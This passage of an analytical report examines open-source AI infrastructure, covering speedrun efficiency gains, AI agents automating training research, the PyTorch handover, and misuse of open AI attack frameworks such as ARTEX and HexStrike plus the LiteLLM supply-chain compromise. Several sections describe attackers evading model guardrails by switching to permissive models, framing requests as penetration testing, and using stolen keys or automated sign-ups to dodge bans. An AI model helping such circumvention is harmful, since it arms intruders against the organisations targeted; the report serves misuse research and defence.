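| Straight from a paper or library | 6.7 times | FlashAttention 3, a library of fast attention routines |
| Earlier work, substantially changed | 3.0 times | Skip connections, taken from the U-Net architecture and applied to transformers |
| The speedrun itself | 1.6 times | Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights) |

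Most of the gain came from borrowing existing work. METR rated how hard each idea was to find, and the easier changes account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. One contestant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated feature that PyTorch's developers had built and just released.

The early records in the NanoGPT speedrun mostly caught up with published research. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the record time had fallen to about three minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. Contributors then cut it by another 20% by autumn, often with improvements not published elsewhere. A third of the records after the first 20 used ideas invented in the speedrun, whereas Muon was the only such idea in the first 20.

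The contest's results don't separate the effect of open code from that of open research, since a contestant may have implemented an idea from a paper. They also exaggerate how fast the field was moving, because contestants were partly catching up on the seven years since GPT-2. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain over those years and estimates it at about 1.6 times a year for models of a fixed size.

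That analysis also suggests that infrastructure contributed little to the speed-up since 2024, nearly all of which came from doing fewer calculations. Doing the same calculations faster, which is what better low-level software achieves, contributed only about 1.1-fold, though the starting code was already highly optimised. For 2019 to 2024, the analysis attributes a factor of about 2.25 to faster software and better use of the chips, but the data are so noisy that the true gain could be negligible.

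The speedrun also uses only eight GPUs, so it doesn't test the main purpose of much infrastructure, which is to let a lab train across thousands of GPUs or serve a model too large for one chip.

Small users have certainly benefited. Andrej Karpathy, whose training code was the contest's starting point, reported that his nanochat project could outscore the original GPT-2 after about three hours and $73 of training (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's 2019 training run cost roughly $43,000. Cheaper chips explain about a tenfold reduction within this 600-fold drop in cost, and better data and methods explain most of the rest. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun's repository.

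### Whether the gains reach the largest models

The Muon optimizer is the best evidence that shared work improves advanced models. Contestants in a training speedrun invented it for a tiny model, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. Few other speedrun tricks are likely to transfer as well to large models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of them probably won't work on bigger models. A learning-rate setting, for example, may help only at the model size it was tuned for.

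Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by METR, found that the biggest efficiency gains come from ideas that help more as models grow. An outsider with eight GPUs may try such an idea, see little benefit and drop it, while a lab with thousands of GPUs can test it at full size and need not share the result. Shared code lets more people propose improvements, but only those with enough computing power can test the ones that matter most at the frontier.

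Sharing also saves labs from finding the same improvement twice. In July METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% gain in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The estimate assumes about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR based the hours on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's guesses, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. If 20 teams each found the same 1% alone, they would spend a total of about $50,000. The $2,500 each would matter to a university group but not to a leading lab. A leading lab's savings would come from improvements that need a large cluster to test, which are the least likely to be public.

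Agents have begun to use the contest's shared work too. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes letting Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the contest in which only the optimiser and a few related settings may change. The aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and Claude got the number of steps down to 2,930, beating the human record of 2,990. They did it largely by combining methods that people had posted in the public repository. When Prime Intellect made them test only their own new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline. Claude found one of its most useful ingredients, a method called Contra-Muon, only because the team restarted it and it looked at the repository again.

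If the contributors had kept their methods private, the agents would have had much less to combine. The agents also used about 14,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 chips. That time would cost about $48,000 at $3.44 an hour, a 2024 rental price for the older H100, although Prime Intellect used chips that were otherwise idle.

By August, Prime Intellect had repeated the test with 18 models. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in under nine days and closed 82% of the gap to the human record. The scores imply that the human record was then about 2,600 steps, so people had moved well past the agents' result from May. Stronger models have come out since, so the finding that agents couldn't produce useful new ideas may already be out of date. If it is, agents will depend less on what people publish.

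### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

PyTorch was already open source when Meta handed it to a foundation in September 2022, so the move changed only who controlled the code. *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA as members of the governing body alongside Meta.

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied the 4,138 people who committed code to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. They worked out each person's employer from email addresses and public profiles. They compared contributions before April 2022, when some companies began to hear of the plan privately, with contributions in the year after the public announcement.

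Chip makers contributed much more after the change. In an average month, about 20% of their contributors committed code, up from about 10%. Yue and Nagle report this as a 47% increase, but their regression coefficients imply that the rate roughly doubled. Google, Intel and Apple all contributed more, and nearly all of Google's commits concerned support for its own AI chips. NVIDIA, which had contributed heavily for years, was the exception. Cloud companies and application developers contributed slightly less than before, but the fall wasn't statistically significant in the more careful comparisons.

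Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what each kind of company stood to lose. Chip makers have to write code that connects their hardware to PyTorch, and that work would have been wasted if Meta had later dropped support for the hardware. Application developers only call PyTorch's public functions, which were unlikely to change much whoever was in charge.

ChatGPT appeared two months after the announcement and could have drawn chip makers to any AI framework, so Yue and Nagle ran the same comparison for TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. They found no comparable rise among chip makers there.

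Meta's participation in PyTorch rose during the private talks about the handover and dropped sharply after the announcement, and several of its experienced maintainers stopped contributing around then. Because Meta's employees had made more than 70% of the commits, PyTorch ended up with only a very small net increase in active contributors. Meta chose the timing, so its staff might have moved on anyway, and Yue and Nagle don't claim that the handover caused the drop.

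The foundation's stated purpose was faster AI research, and the study doesn't show that it achieved this. A commit that makes PyTorch run better on an Intel chip helps Intel's customers a lot but doesn't help most other users. Commits also don't measure how quickly anyone trains a model, and the data stop in 2023. The study does support the narrower claim that companies invest more in shared infrastructure when no rival or supplier can shut them out of it, and that the extra effort goes into supporting more kinds of hardware. This gives AMD a reason to hesitate before writing much code for Slurm, which NVIDIA now controls, even though the GPL guarantees AMD the right to use it.

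### Leaders and followers

Publishing software narrows the gap between labs when it gives followers something the leader already has. Suppose a leading lab has 100,000 GPUs and private software that gets twice as much training out of each GPU as the public software does. A follower has 10,000 GPUs and uses the public version, so the leader can do 20 times as much training. If somebody publishes software as good as the leader's, the ratio drops to 10. If somebody publishes an improvement that neither lab had, both labs speed up by the same factor and the ratio stays at 20.

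At the speedrun's rate of about 1.6 times a year, the follower would need roughly a year and a half to make up the twofold software difference alone, even if the leader made no progress in that time. Publication of the leader's software could save the follower that time, but it would still be 90,000 GPUs short. Leading labs also have little reason to publish whatever keeps them ahead, so the code that would help followers most usually stays private. Large companies also benefit from the code that does get published, which is part of the argument that openness entrenches them.

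Code written for a particular chip can help followers more than leaders, though. US export rules restrict Chinese companies' access to NVIDIA's most advanced chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. In December 2026 TechNode reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published the code it uses in production to run its models on Ascend chips. DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. The code could greatly help a Chinese company that has Ascend chips but no team to write fast software for them, while an American lab with plenty of NVIDIA chips gains almost nothing from it.

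Earlier, in February 2025, DeepSeek published several pieces of its own infrastructure, including FlashMLA, a fast attention routine for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which the leading American labs could use as easily as anyone else. By contrast, the December release helps Huawei, much as better PyTorch support helped Intel and Google, because good free software makes a company's chips easier to sell.

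The Ascend code is for inference, so it mainly lowers the cost of serving existing models. It also helps somewhat with training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of answers to learn from. But it can't increase the number of chips Huawei makes. DeepSeek's remark about live traffic doesn't show how the cost compares with using NVIDIA's chips, and there is no evidence yet of how much outside companies gain from the code.

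### Studies that could measure the effect

Researchers could rerun the data-science contest, giving every team the same coding agent but only some teams the open libraries. If the teams without the libraries did almost as well, that would show that agents can replace much of the shared code, at least for small jobs. Giving some teams more GPUs than others would also show whether libraries matter less when a team has few GPUs.

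For larger models, a project like vLLM could give new features to a random half of the university groups that ask for them, then release them to everybody after three months. The maintainers could compare how many experiments the groups with and without the features finished on the same hardware. The project would be less open for those months, and contributors might reasonably object.

Nobody outside the leading labs can measure progress at the frontier, because the labs don't publish how efficient their private software is. An independent body could ask each lab to train a model of an agreed size to an agreed loss once a year, first with its own software and then with the best public code, and to report the computing power each run used. The difference would show how far private infrastructure is ahead. If it shrank, especially soon after a major release, that would suggest that publication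 helps followers. Labs might refuse, since competitors would learn how much they could gain by catching up. People also disagree about whether faster progress would be good, along the same lines as they disagree about publishing powerful code.

DeepSeek's release makes a cheaper study possible. Several Chinese hosting companies could record how many tokens per second they get from each Ascend chip before and after adopting the published code, and companies that use other Chinese chips could serve as a comparison. The recording would have to start soon, because companies that have already switched may not have kept their old figures.

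## Whether openly shared AI code leads to more misuse

Shared infrastructure saves time for everyone who uses it, including hackers. The strongest case for withholding code is for autonomous attack agents, several of which are now open source. Criminals and government hackers have used some of them. Whether publishing these agents led to more misuse depends on what those people would have done without them.

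### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to estimate it for AI models whose weights anyone can download. An analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, then works out how much of that harm already happens and what defences exist. The analyst then gives evidence that the release adds harm, estimates how hard the added harm would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

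"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a paper from February 2024, rated the added risk from open image models as considerable, because people can adapt them to make sexual images of a specific person and run them on a laptop. It rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and the researchers knew of no case in which somebody had done it successfully with an open model. The low rating also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

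The same steps work for code, but with a different comparison. An attack framework usually contains no model of its own, so the alternative to using it is the same model without the framework, plus older hacking tools and any agent software already on sale.

Suppose that attackers use a published tool in 100 break-ins, and that they would have managed 80 of them without it. Publishing the tool added 20 break-ins. If security teams used the same tool to fix weaknesses that would have led to 30 other break-ins, publishing it reduced harm overall. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting every attack that involved a tool overstates the harm its publication caused. Kapoor and colleagues' steps cover only the added harm, and they say their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

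### What a framework adds to a model

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points. Testers and criminals have long used the same software. Metasploit, a testing framework, is free, and criminals widely adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial one. The newer AI frameworks connect a language model to a hundred or more existing security tools. They split a goal into smaller jobs, assign them to several agents and track what the agents find.

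The code around a model can matter a lot. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own framework, did about as well as the strongest professionals, though it raised more false alarms than people did. Existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, so they could also help companies that can't afford many human testers. Stronger models may need less help from the code around them, which would make a published framework less important to both attackers and defenders.

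Skilled attackers can build their own attack frameworks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025. The group connected open-source testing tools to Claude Code and let the agent run much of the operation. It needed public tools but no ready-made attack framework. Publishing such a framework should therefore make the most difference to people who couldn't or wouldn't have built their own.

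### HexStrike, Villager and CyberStrikeAI

HexStrike AI, which its developer Muhammad Osama published on GitHub, lets models such as Claude and GPT use about 150 security tools. About two weeks after version 6.0 came out, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were discussing on forums how to use it against three newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking equipment, according to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025). Attackers were already exploiting one of those flaws when it was disclosed, so at least some of them probably did so without HexStrike.

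Check Point's Amit Weigman said that a task that might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes". He was describing the time to start the task, not to finish it, and iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* pointed out that nobody had yet tested the tool independently. Osama said he had built it for defenders, who could use the same technology to find and patch flaws faster.

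The evidence on Villager is weaker still. Cyberspike, a group based in China, put this framework on PyPI in July 2025. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, counted 10,030 downloads in its first two months, and The Hacker News (2025) reported nearly 11,000, probably because the number was still rising. These counts may exceed the number of users, because one person, or an automated system that copies the whole registry, can download a package many times. Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents. They named no victims, but they found reasons for suspicion. Villager's working environments erase their own logs after 24 hours, and an earlier Cyberspike product contained a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers.

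CyberStrikeAI has a firmer link to an attack. The security company Team Cymru reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that it found the tool on 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Amazon had already connected one of these addresses to a campaign against FortiGate firewalls. An attacker with little skill got into more than 600 of the devices in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

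Amazon attributed the scale of the campaign to commercial AI services, and nobody has reported how much CyberStrikeAI contributed. Team Cymru doesn't report what the users of the other 20 addresses were doing. Most of those servers were in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, where legitimate testers would probably also use a Chinese developer's tool.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked attacker using HexStrike and another open framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. This is better evidence than a forum post or a download, because Google's analysts examined actual operations. They didn't report whether the attacker breached either target.

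### ARTEX

By November 2026 there was much stronger evidence of misuse. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had published ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, on GitHub in July for authorised testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026)).

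iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists the known attacks. A Chinese-speaking attacker exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. A Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Another China-aligned group broke into the IT company ConnectWise and tried to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Investigators found at least 162 compromised, about 7%. Some news stories report all 2,250 as accessed, but the FBI described attempted sign-ins, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

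Most attempts failed, but trying takes an attacker little effort when agents do the work. Check Point got a rare view of the operators' side because ten ARTEX users had left their databases open to the internet. In one campaign against cryptocurrency targets, the operator set 292 objectives and then gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but earned nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft (IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026)).

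Estimates of how many systems host ARTEX vary widely. Check Point found 2,557 that had hosted it, 1,608 of them live. The scanning company Censys found 1,465, but about 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct (Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026)). The security firm Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host it (reported on the same page as *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*).

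None of these figures is a count of attackers. Silas Cutler of Censys said that authorised testers may run some of the exposed systems, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. About one host in ten also ran another program that Censys classes as a threat, such as Cobalt Strike, but testers use Cobalt Strike too. The counts also miss every copy behind a firewall, where careful attackers and professional testers would probably keep theirs.

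### Which models the attackers used

A framework can't do much without a model, and a company can cut attackers off only from a model that it hosts itself.

| Tool and case | Models reported |
| --- | --- |
| HexStrike AI, forum posts in 2025 | Works with Claude, GPT and Copilot; the criminals' choice is unknown |
| Villager, no known victims | DeepSeek |
| CyberStrikeAI, FortiGate campaign | Claude and DeepSeek in the campaign as a whole |
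| HexStrike and Strix, two East Asian firms | Google named none |
| PentAGI and similar frameworks, in Anthropic's cases | Claude, sometimes alongside others |
| ARTEX, South Korean banks | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Claude Code and Grok |
| ARTEX, ten exposed databases | Mostly Chinese models; American ones on three |

The Hacker News (2026) names the models used in the FortiGate campaign, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) names those used in the bank attacks.

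Closed models were thus involved in several of the best-documented cases, but nobody has published how often this happens. The closest figure is that three of the ten exposed ARTEX systems had American models set up. Ten operators careless enough to leave their systems exposed are a poor sample of all operators, and an operator who sets up a model may not use it much.

Anthropic has far more cases, but they all come from its own customers. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the set isn't representative even of Anthropic's bans. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score measures how worrying an account's use of AI was and doesn't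 predict whether an attack would succeed.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which is closed commercial agent software. This counts against the view that open code is the main problem, though Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts also used an open attack framework. They expect that as more people learn to ask models for the same techniques, the software around the model will become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

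Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that several operations ran on PentAGI, another public framework, or on versions derived from it. A lone French-speaking activist used a public framework and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly political organisations, media outlets and their suppliers. The activist also used Claude to write a new exploit and build custom tools, so the framework was only part of the help. A Russian espionage group in the same report automated much of its work with its own workflows. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical.

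Check Point's findings seem to have shifted during the year. In July its head of threat intelligence, Sergey Shykevich, told Defense One (2026) that major commercial AI providers remained hackers' primary choice. In November the company found that Chinese models dominated the ten ARTEX databases. Attackers may have switched models, or ARTEX users may differ from other hackers. The FBI's explanation is that DeepSeek's Flash models are capable and cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when users described their work as penetration testing.

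### Controlling the code, the model or the account

ARTEX's developer withdrew the original from GitHub on 8 October, a day after the security company CrowdStrike linked it to the bank attacks, and announced a closed version for paying customers. A month later Censys still found more than a thousand exposed copies, and forks and archives were still circulating. A stricter licence wouldn't have stopped the attackers either. The developer could realistically have controlled the code only before July, and HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI were already public by then.

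Controls at the model level worked slightly better. In the ten exposed databases, Check Point saw guardrails activate only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model. The guardrails deprived the attacker of a strong model but didn't stop the attack. Switching is easy because frameworks of this kind accept models from many suppliers. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's September report ran an open-source testing platform through a model gateway. DeepSeek also usually publishes its weights, so an attacker whose account it closed could still use the model.

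Closed models also have an advantage because the companies that run them can ban accounts and often notice attacks before the victims do. Check Point found that in most cases the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victim's security software, had revealed the use of AI. However, Google reports that attackers now use automated sign-ups and shared middlemen to get around bans and usage limits. Others steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use a model. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for about a month. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner paid for the computing power, and the activity appeared to be the owner's.

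Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. This suggests that strict control of a model can work for a while. But a lack of detected abuse is weaker evidence than a measured rate of abuse, and attackers who get good results from a cheap model may see no need to try to get past the safeguards.

Providers can therefore slow attackers and watch them, while a framework's developer has almost no control after release. Organisations can still protect themselves, and the FBI advised them to restrict access to their cloud administration pages, limit how often anyone can call sensitive services, and check for unusual logins. Many ARTEX attacks relied on weak or known passwords and on logins without a second step. Fixing these weaknesses costs far less than building a defence against AI, and it also stops attackers who don't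 use AI. But an organisation has to fix all its forgotten systems, and ARTEX is especially good at finding those.

### What the developers of a deepfake tool could do

Some developers of risky code try to discourage harmful use. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. The project opposed fake news and pornography made without consent, but its software was under the GPL, which lets people run a program for any purpose.

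The project's leaders felt that this left them little control. They couldn't forbid particular uses, and changing the licence would have required the agreement of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. They considered a filter to block pornographic images, but expected someone to remove it and publish a fork. One leader feared that users would then move to the fork and lose contact with the people who enforced the rules.

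The GPL allowed the filter, but it also let others remove it. One participant thought a filter would still have stopped many people, because those who wanted to make such videos mostly cared about the result and didn't want to learn how the software worked. The leaders had also chosen the GPL themselves when they rewrote the original code. Widder and colleagues note that one of them lamented the lack of control without mentioning that choice. A use-restricted licence would have given them a legal claim against misuse, although it would not have been easy to enforce.

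The project had other ways to discourage misuse. It published a statement against unethical uses, banned people who asked for help with pornography and refused to teach them. Technical help was valuable because good results were hard to achieve. Outside pressure also had an effect. GitHub had put the project behind a login page, and the leaders had to adopt a code of conduct to get that barrier removed.

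There were limits to what the leaders would do about misuse. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, but kept using the reports because they helped to improve the software. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faulty code from harms caused by what people do with code that works. Open development helps to find the first kind but may make the second worse, since every repair also helps people who use the software in ways the leaders disapprove of.

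Refusing to help users is probably less effective against misuse of attack frameworks today. A deepfake maker in 2022 might have needed an expert's help on a chat server, whereas an ARTEX user can type an objective in plain language and ask a coding agent about any problems. The study covers one project and relies on its members' accounts of their own conduct, so it is better evidence of how developers reason than of how much harm their rules prevented.

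### How far the evidence goes

People who think published attack code adds to misuse can cite ARTEX. Within about four months of its release, a criminal gang, a bank thief and at least two espionage groups had used the free program. It was withdrawn too late to prevent this. Espionage groups can usually write their own tools, so ARTEX presumably saved them work. The ARTEMIS test suggests why a good framework would do so. People who had never attempted such attacks before may have gained the most.

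Those who doubt that openly shared code increases misuse can argue that many of the same attacks would have happened with another tool. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the hosts that ran ARTEX, which suggests that their operators collect tools and could easily do without one of them. Claude Code was common among banned accounts even though nobody had published its source for use in attacks. The victims often had weak passwords, and most campaigns compromised only a small share of their targets. Defenders also got a cheap way to test systems that they could never afford to pay people to test.

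ARTEX probably made some attacks faster and more numerous, since its popularity is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed or never started without it. For HexStrike in 2025 and for Villager, the evidence shows little more than interest.

Judging releases one at a time can also understate their combined risk. If five similar frameworks are public, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each has a marginal risk near zero, but removing all five might change a lot. Someone who publishes the fifth can truthfully say that attackers already had four others, as several of the deepfake developers said about competing programs. That comparison is fair for the publisher's own decision but misleading for a government or a site like GitHub, which can set a rule for the whole group.

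### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic could answer part of this question with records it already has. Guru and colleagues could sort the 832 accounts by whether the person used a public attack framework, a private one, an ordinary coding agent or only the chat window. If accounts with public frameworks did more damage than others at the same skill level, that would support the case for restricting those frameworks. Other AI companies, including DeepSeek, would need to do the same because attackers move between suppliers. Public frameworks often send recognisable instructions to the model, which should make the sorting easier, at least until attackers edit those instructions.

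A controlled experiment would show how much the code itself helps attackers. Researchers could give volunteers with little hacking experience the same model and the same practice network, and let a random half also use a public framework. Both groups should have an ordinary coding agent, since real attackers would otherwise use one. A second trial could give the framework to small companies' IT staff and count how many weaknesses they find and fix. Together, the results would let readers compare the harm with the benefit, which none of the current figures allow.

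Investigators who respond to break-ins could also record which framework and model the attacker used, how they paid for the model and how they got in. Over a year or two, investigators could compare how many attacks of each type occurred before and after a major framework came out. Attacks made without AI would serve as a rough control, though defenders' habits and the models would also change during that time.

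Censys or Check Point could meanwhile try to identify the owners of a random sample of ARTEX hosts. Even partial results would reduce the uncertainty, because it isn't known whether most of these machines belong to criminals or to testers who forgot to set a password.

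## Whether shared code is more secure, and who must keep it so

Many developers believe that shared code is safer because defenders can read it as easily as attackers can. The best-known version of this idea is the programmer Eric Raymond's line from the 1990s, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". But publishing code protects users only if someone who understands the flaw looks at the right file and the fix then reaches everyone who runs the code. Open licences allow anyone to do this work but don't fund it.

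### One mistake in several inference servers

In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several inference servers contained nearly the same dangerous code. The code unpacked messages between a server's processes with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Unpacking pickle data can run commands hidden in it, so anyone who could reach the connection between those processes over a network might take control of the machine.

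Oligo had first found the problem in Meta's Llama software, and Meta fixed it in October 2024 by switching to a plain data format. Oligo then found it in vLLM, in a rival project called SGLang, and in servers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and the AI company Modular. Developers had spread the problem by copying code. A comment in one SGLang file credited vLLM as its source, and Modular had borrowed from both projects.

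This is evidence against the idea that enough readers will find every fault. vLLM is among the most widely read code in AI, and Python's documentation warns about pickle, yet the other projects didn't promptly remove the same pattern after Meta published its fix. Many people read code to find something they can reuse, and may never check it for faults. On the other hand, Oligo could trace the copies between projects because it could read them. If a closed inference server contains the same lines, its customers will have trouble finding out.

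### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses, and didn't need a flaw in LiteLLM's own code. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, somebody exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository in late February and stole an access token, which lets a program act on a user's behalf. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the stolen access survived. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used it to replace most published versions of a Trivy component with malicious ones. The scanner still gave normal results, so its users had no obvious sign of trouble.

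LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the malicious one. That version stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The group then uploaded two poisoned LiteLLM releases, 13 minutes apart, which collected passwords, cloud credentials and API keys. The malicious code in the first release ran only when a program used the gateway, while the code in the second ran whenever Python started on the machine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the source code on GitHub stayed clean because the attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI.

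A bug in the attackers' malware exposed them. It started so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware while testing a plug-in that had installed LiteLLM in the background. When a warning appeared on GitHub, 121 hijacked accounts flooded the discussion with comments within minutes. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the bug.

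### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installation. Trend Micro says about three hours.

PyPI's figure for how long the poisoned LiteLLM versions were available is the most credible, because PyPI runs the registry and its download counts don't fit the shorter estimate of forty minutes. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which gives only 68,000 installations of all versions in forty minutes.

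### How many organisations were exposed

In August 2026 several security companies analysed files that the attackers had captured. The counts differ mainly because the companies counted different things.

Hudson Rock (2026) obtained an archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of them, all taken from automated build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. The security company CloudSEK reported more than 2,500 organisations from about 434,000 files, but warned that these totals "are not a victim count", according to The Hacker News (2026). But the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, a machine-written summary, describes all of the organisations as affected, and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* misreports the 434,000 files as software pipelines.

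*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the threat intelligence vendor SOCRadar, draws on 2,188 records with dates, one for each organisation.

| Records | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Organisations with dated records | 2,188 |
| Already in the data before 24 March | 2,085 |
| First seen on 24 March | 103 |

The attackers had collected data from 95% of these organisations before they published the poisoned LiteLLM releases. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the first malicious build of the Trivy scanner. Most of the exposure that news reports attribute to LiteLLM therefore probably came through Trivy.

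The remaining 103 organisations aren't a count of LiteLLM's victims either, because some of them may have been using Trivy, and some of the other 2,085 may also have installed the poisoned releases. GitGuardian (2026) notes that many of the files contain nothing that identifies their owner. SOCRadar rated only 56% of its matches as high confidence, and a match shows whose system a file came from, not that anyone used the stolen credentials. The clearest harm SOCRadar reports came from the Trivy stage, when attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

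### What depended on the code being open

Openness helped the attackers in two ways. Trivy's misconfigured workflow ran when strangers proposed changes, and a closed project wouldn't normally accept such proposals. Free licences also let other developers build LiteLLM into their own tools, including the agent framework CrewAI and the experiment tracker MLflow, so many people who installed LiteLLM that day may not have known they were using it.

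The rest of the attack depended on automatic distribution. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to install whichever version was latest. Reading LiteLLM's source on GitHub wouldn't have revealed the malware, because it wasn't there. Closed software can also spread malware through its updates. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' proprietary network-management software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them.

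Users could have avoided the poisoned releases without reading any code. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, was safe because it specified exact versions of its components. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the version and a checksum of each package, and waiting about three days before installing anything new. Waiting also delays urgent fixes unless users make an exception for them, and it works only if researchers or less cautious users find the malware in the meantime.

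BerriAI tightened its release process after March, but attackers got through it on 21 October. GitGuardian traces the attack to an administrative key that somebody had left in a file in a public repository. The file was gone by then, but the key still worked more than four months later. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers used three engineers' GitHub accounts to make the release pipeline take its code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The poisoned version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes.

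The pipeline also signed the poisoned release, so a valid signature proved only that the package had come from BerriAI's system. The official source was again clean, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. A public key leak is a risk of working in the open, although companies leak keys in other ways too. Open code also has a defence that closed code lacks, because outsiders can rebuild a release from the public source and compare the result with the published package. This works only if the build process gives identical output each time and somebody makes the comparison before everyone installs the package.

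Enterprise customers who got LiteLLM from its private registry weren't affected in October. Free users might reasonably worry that open-core companies will start charging for safe delivery.

### Cal.com closes its code

In April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing the code of its main product after five years as an open-source company. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, argued that AI had become so good at finding flaws in readable code that publishing it was like "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". According to FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*, Cal.com still offers a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, but has rewritten the login and data-handling parts of its commercial product.

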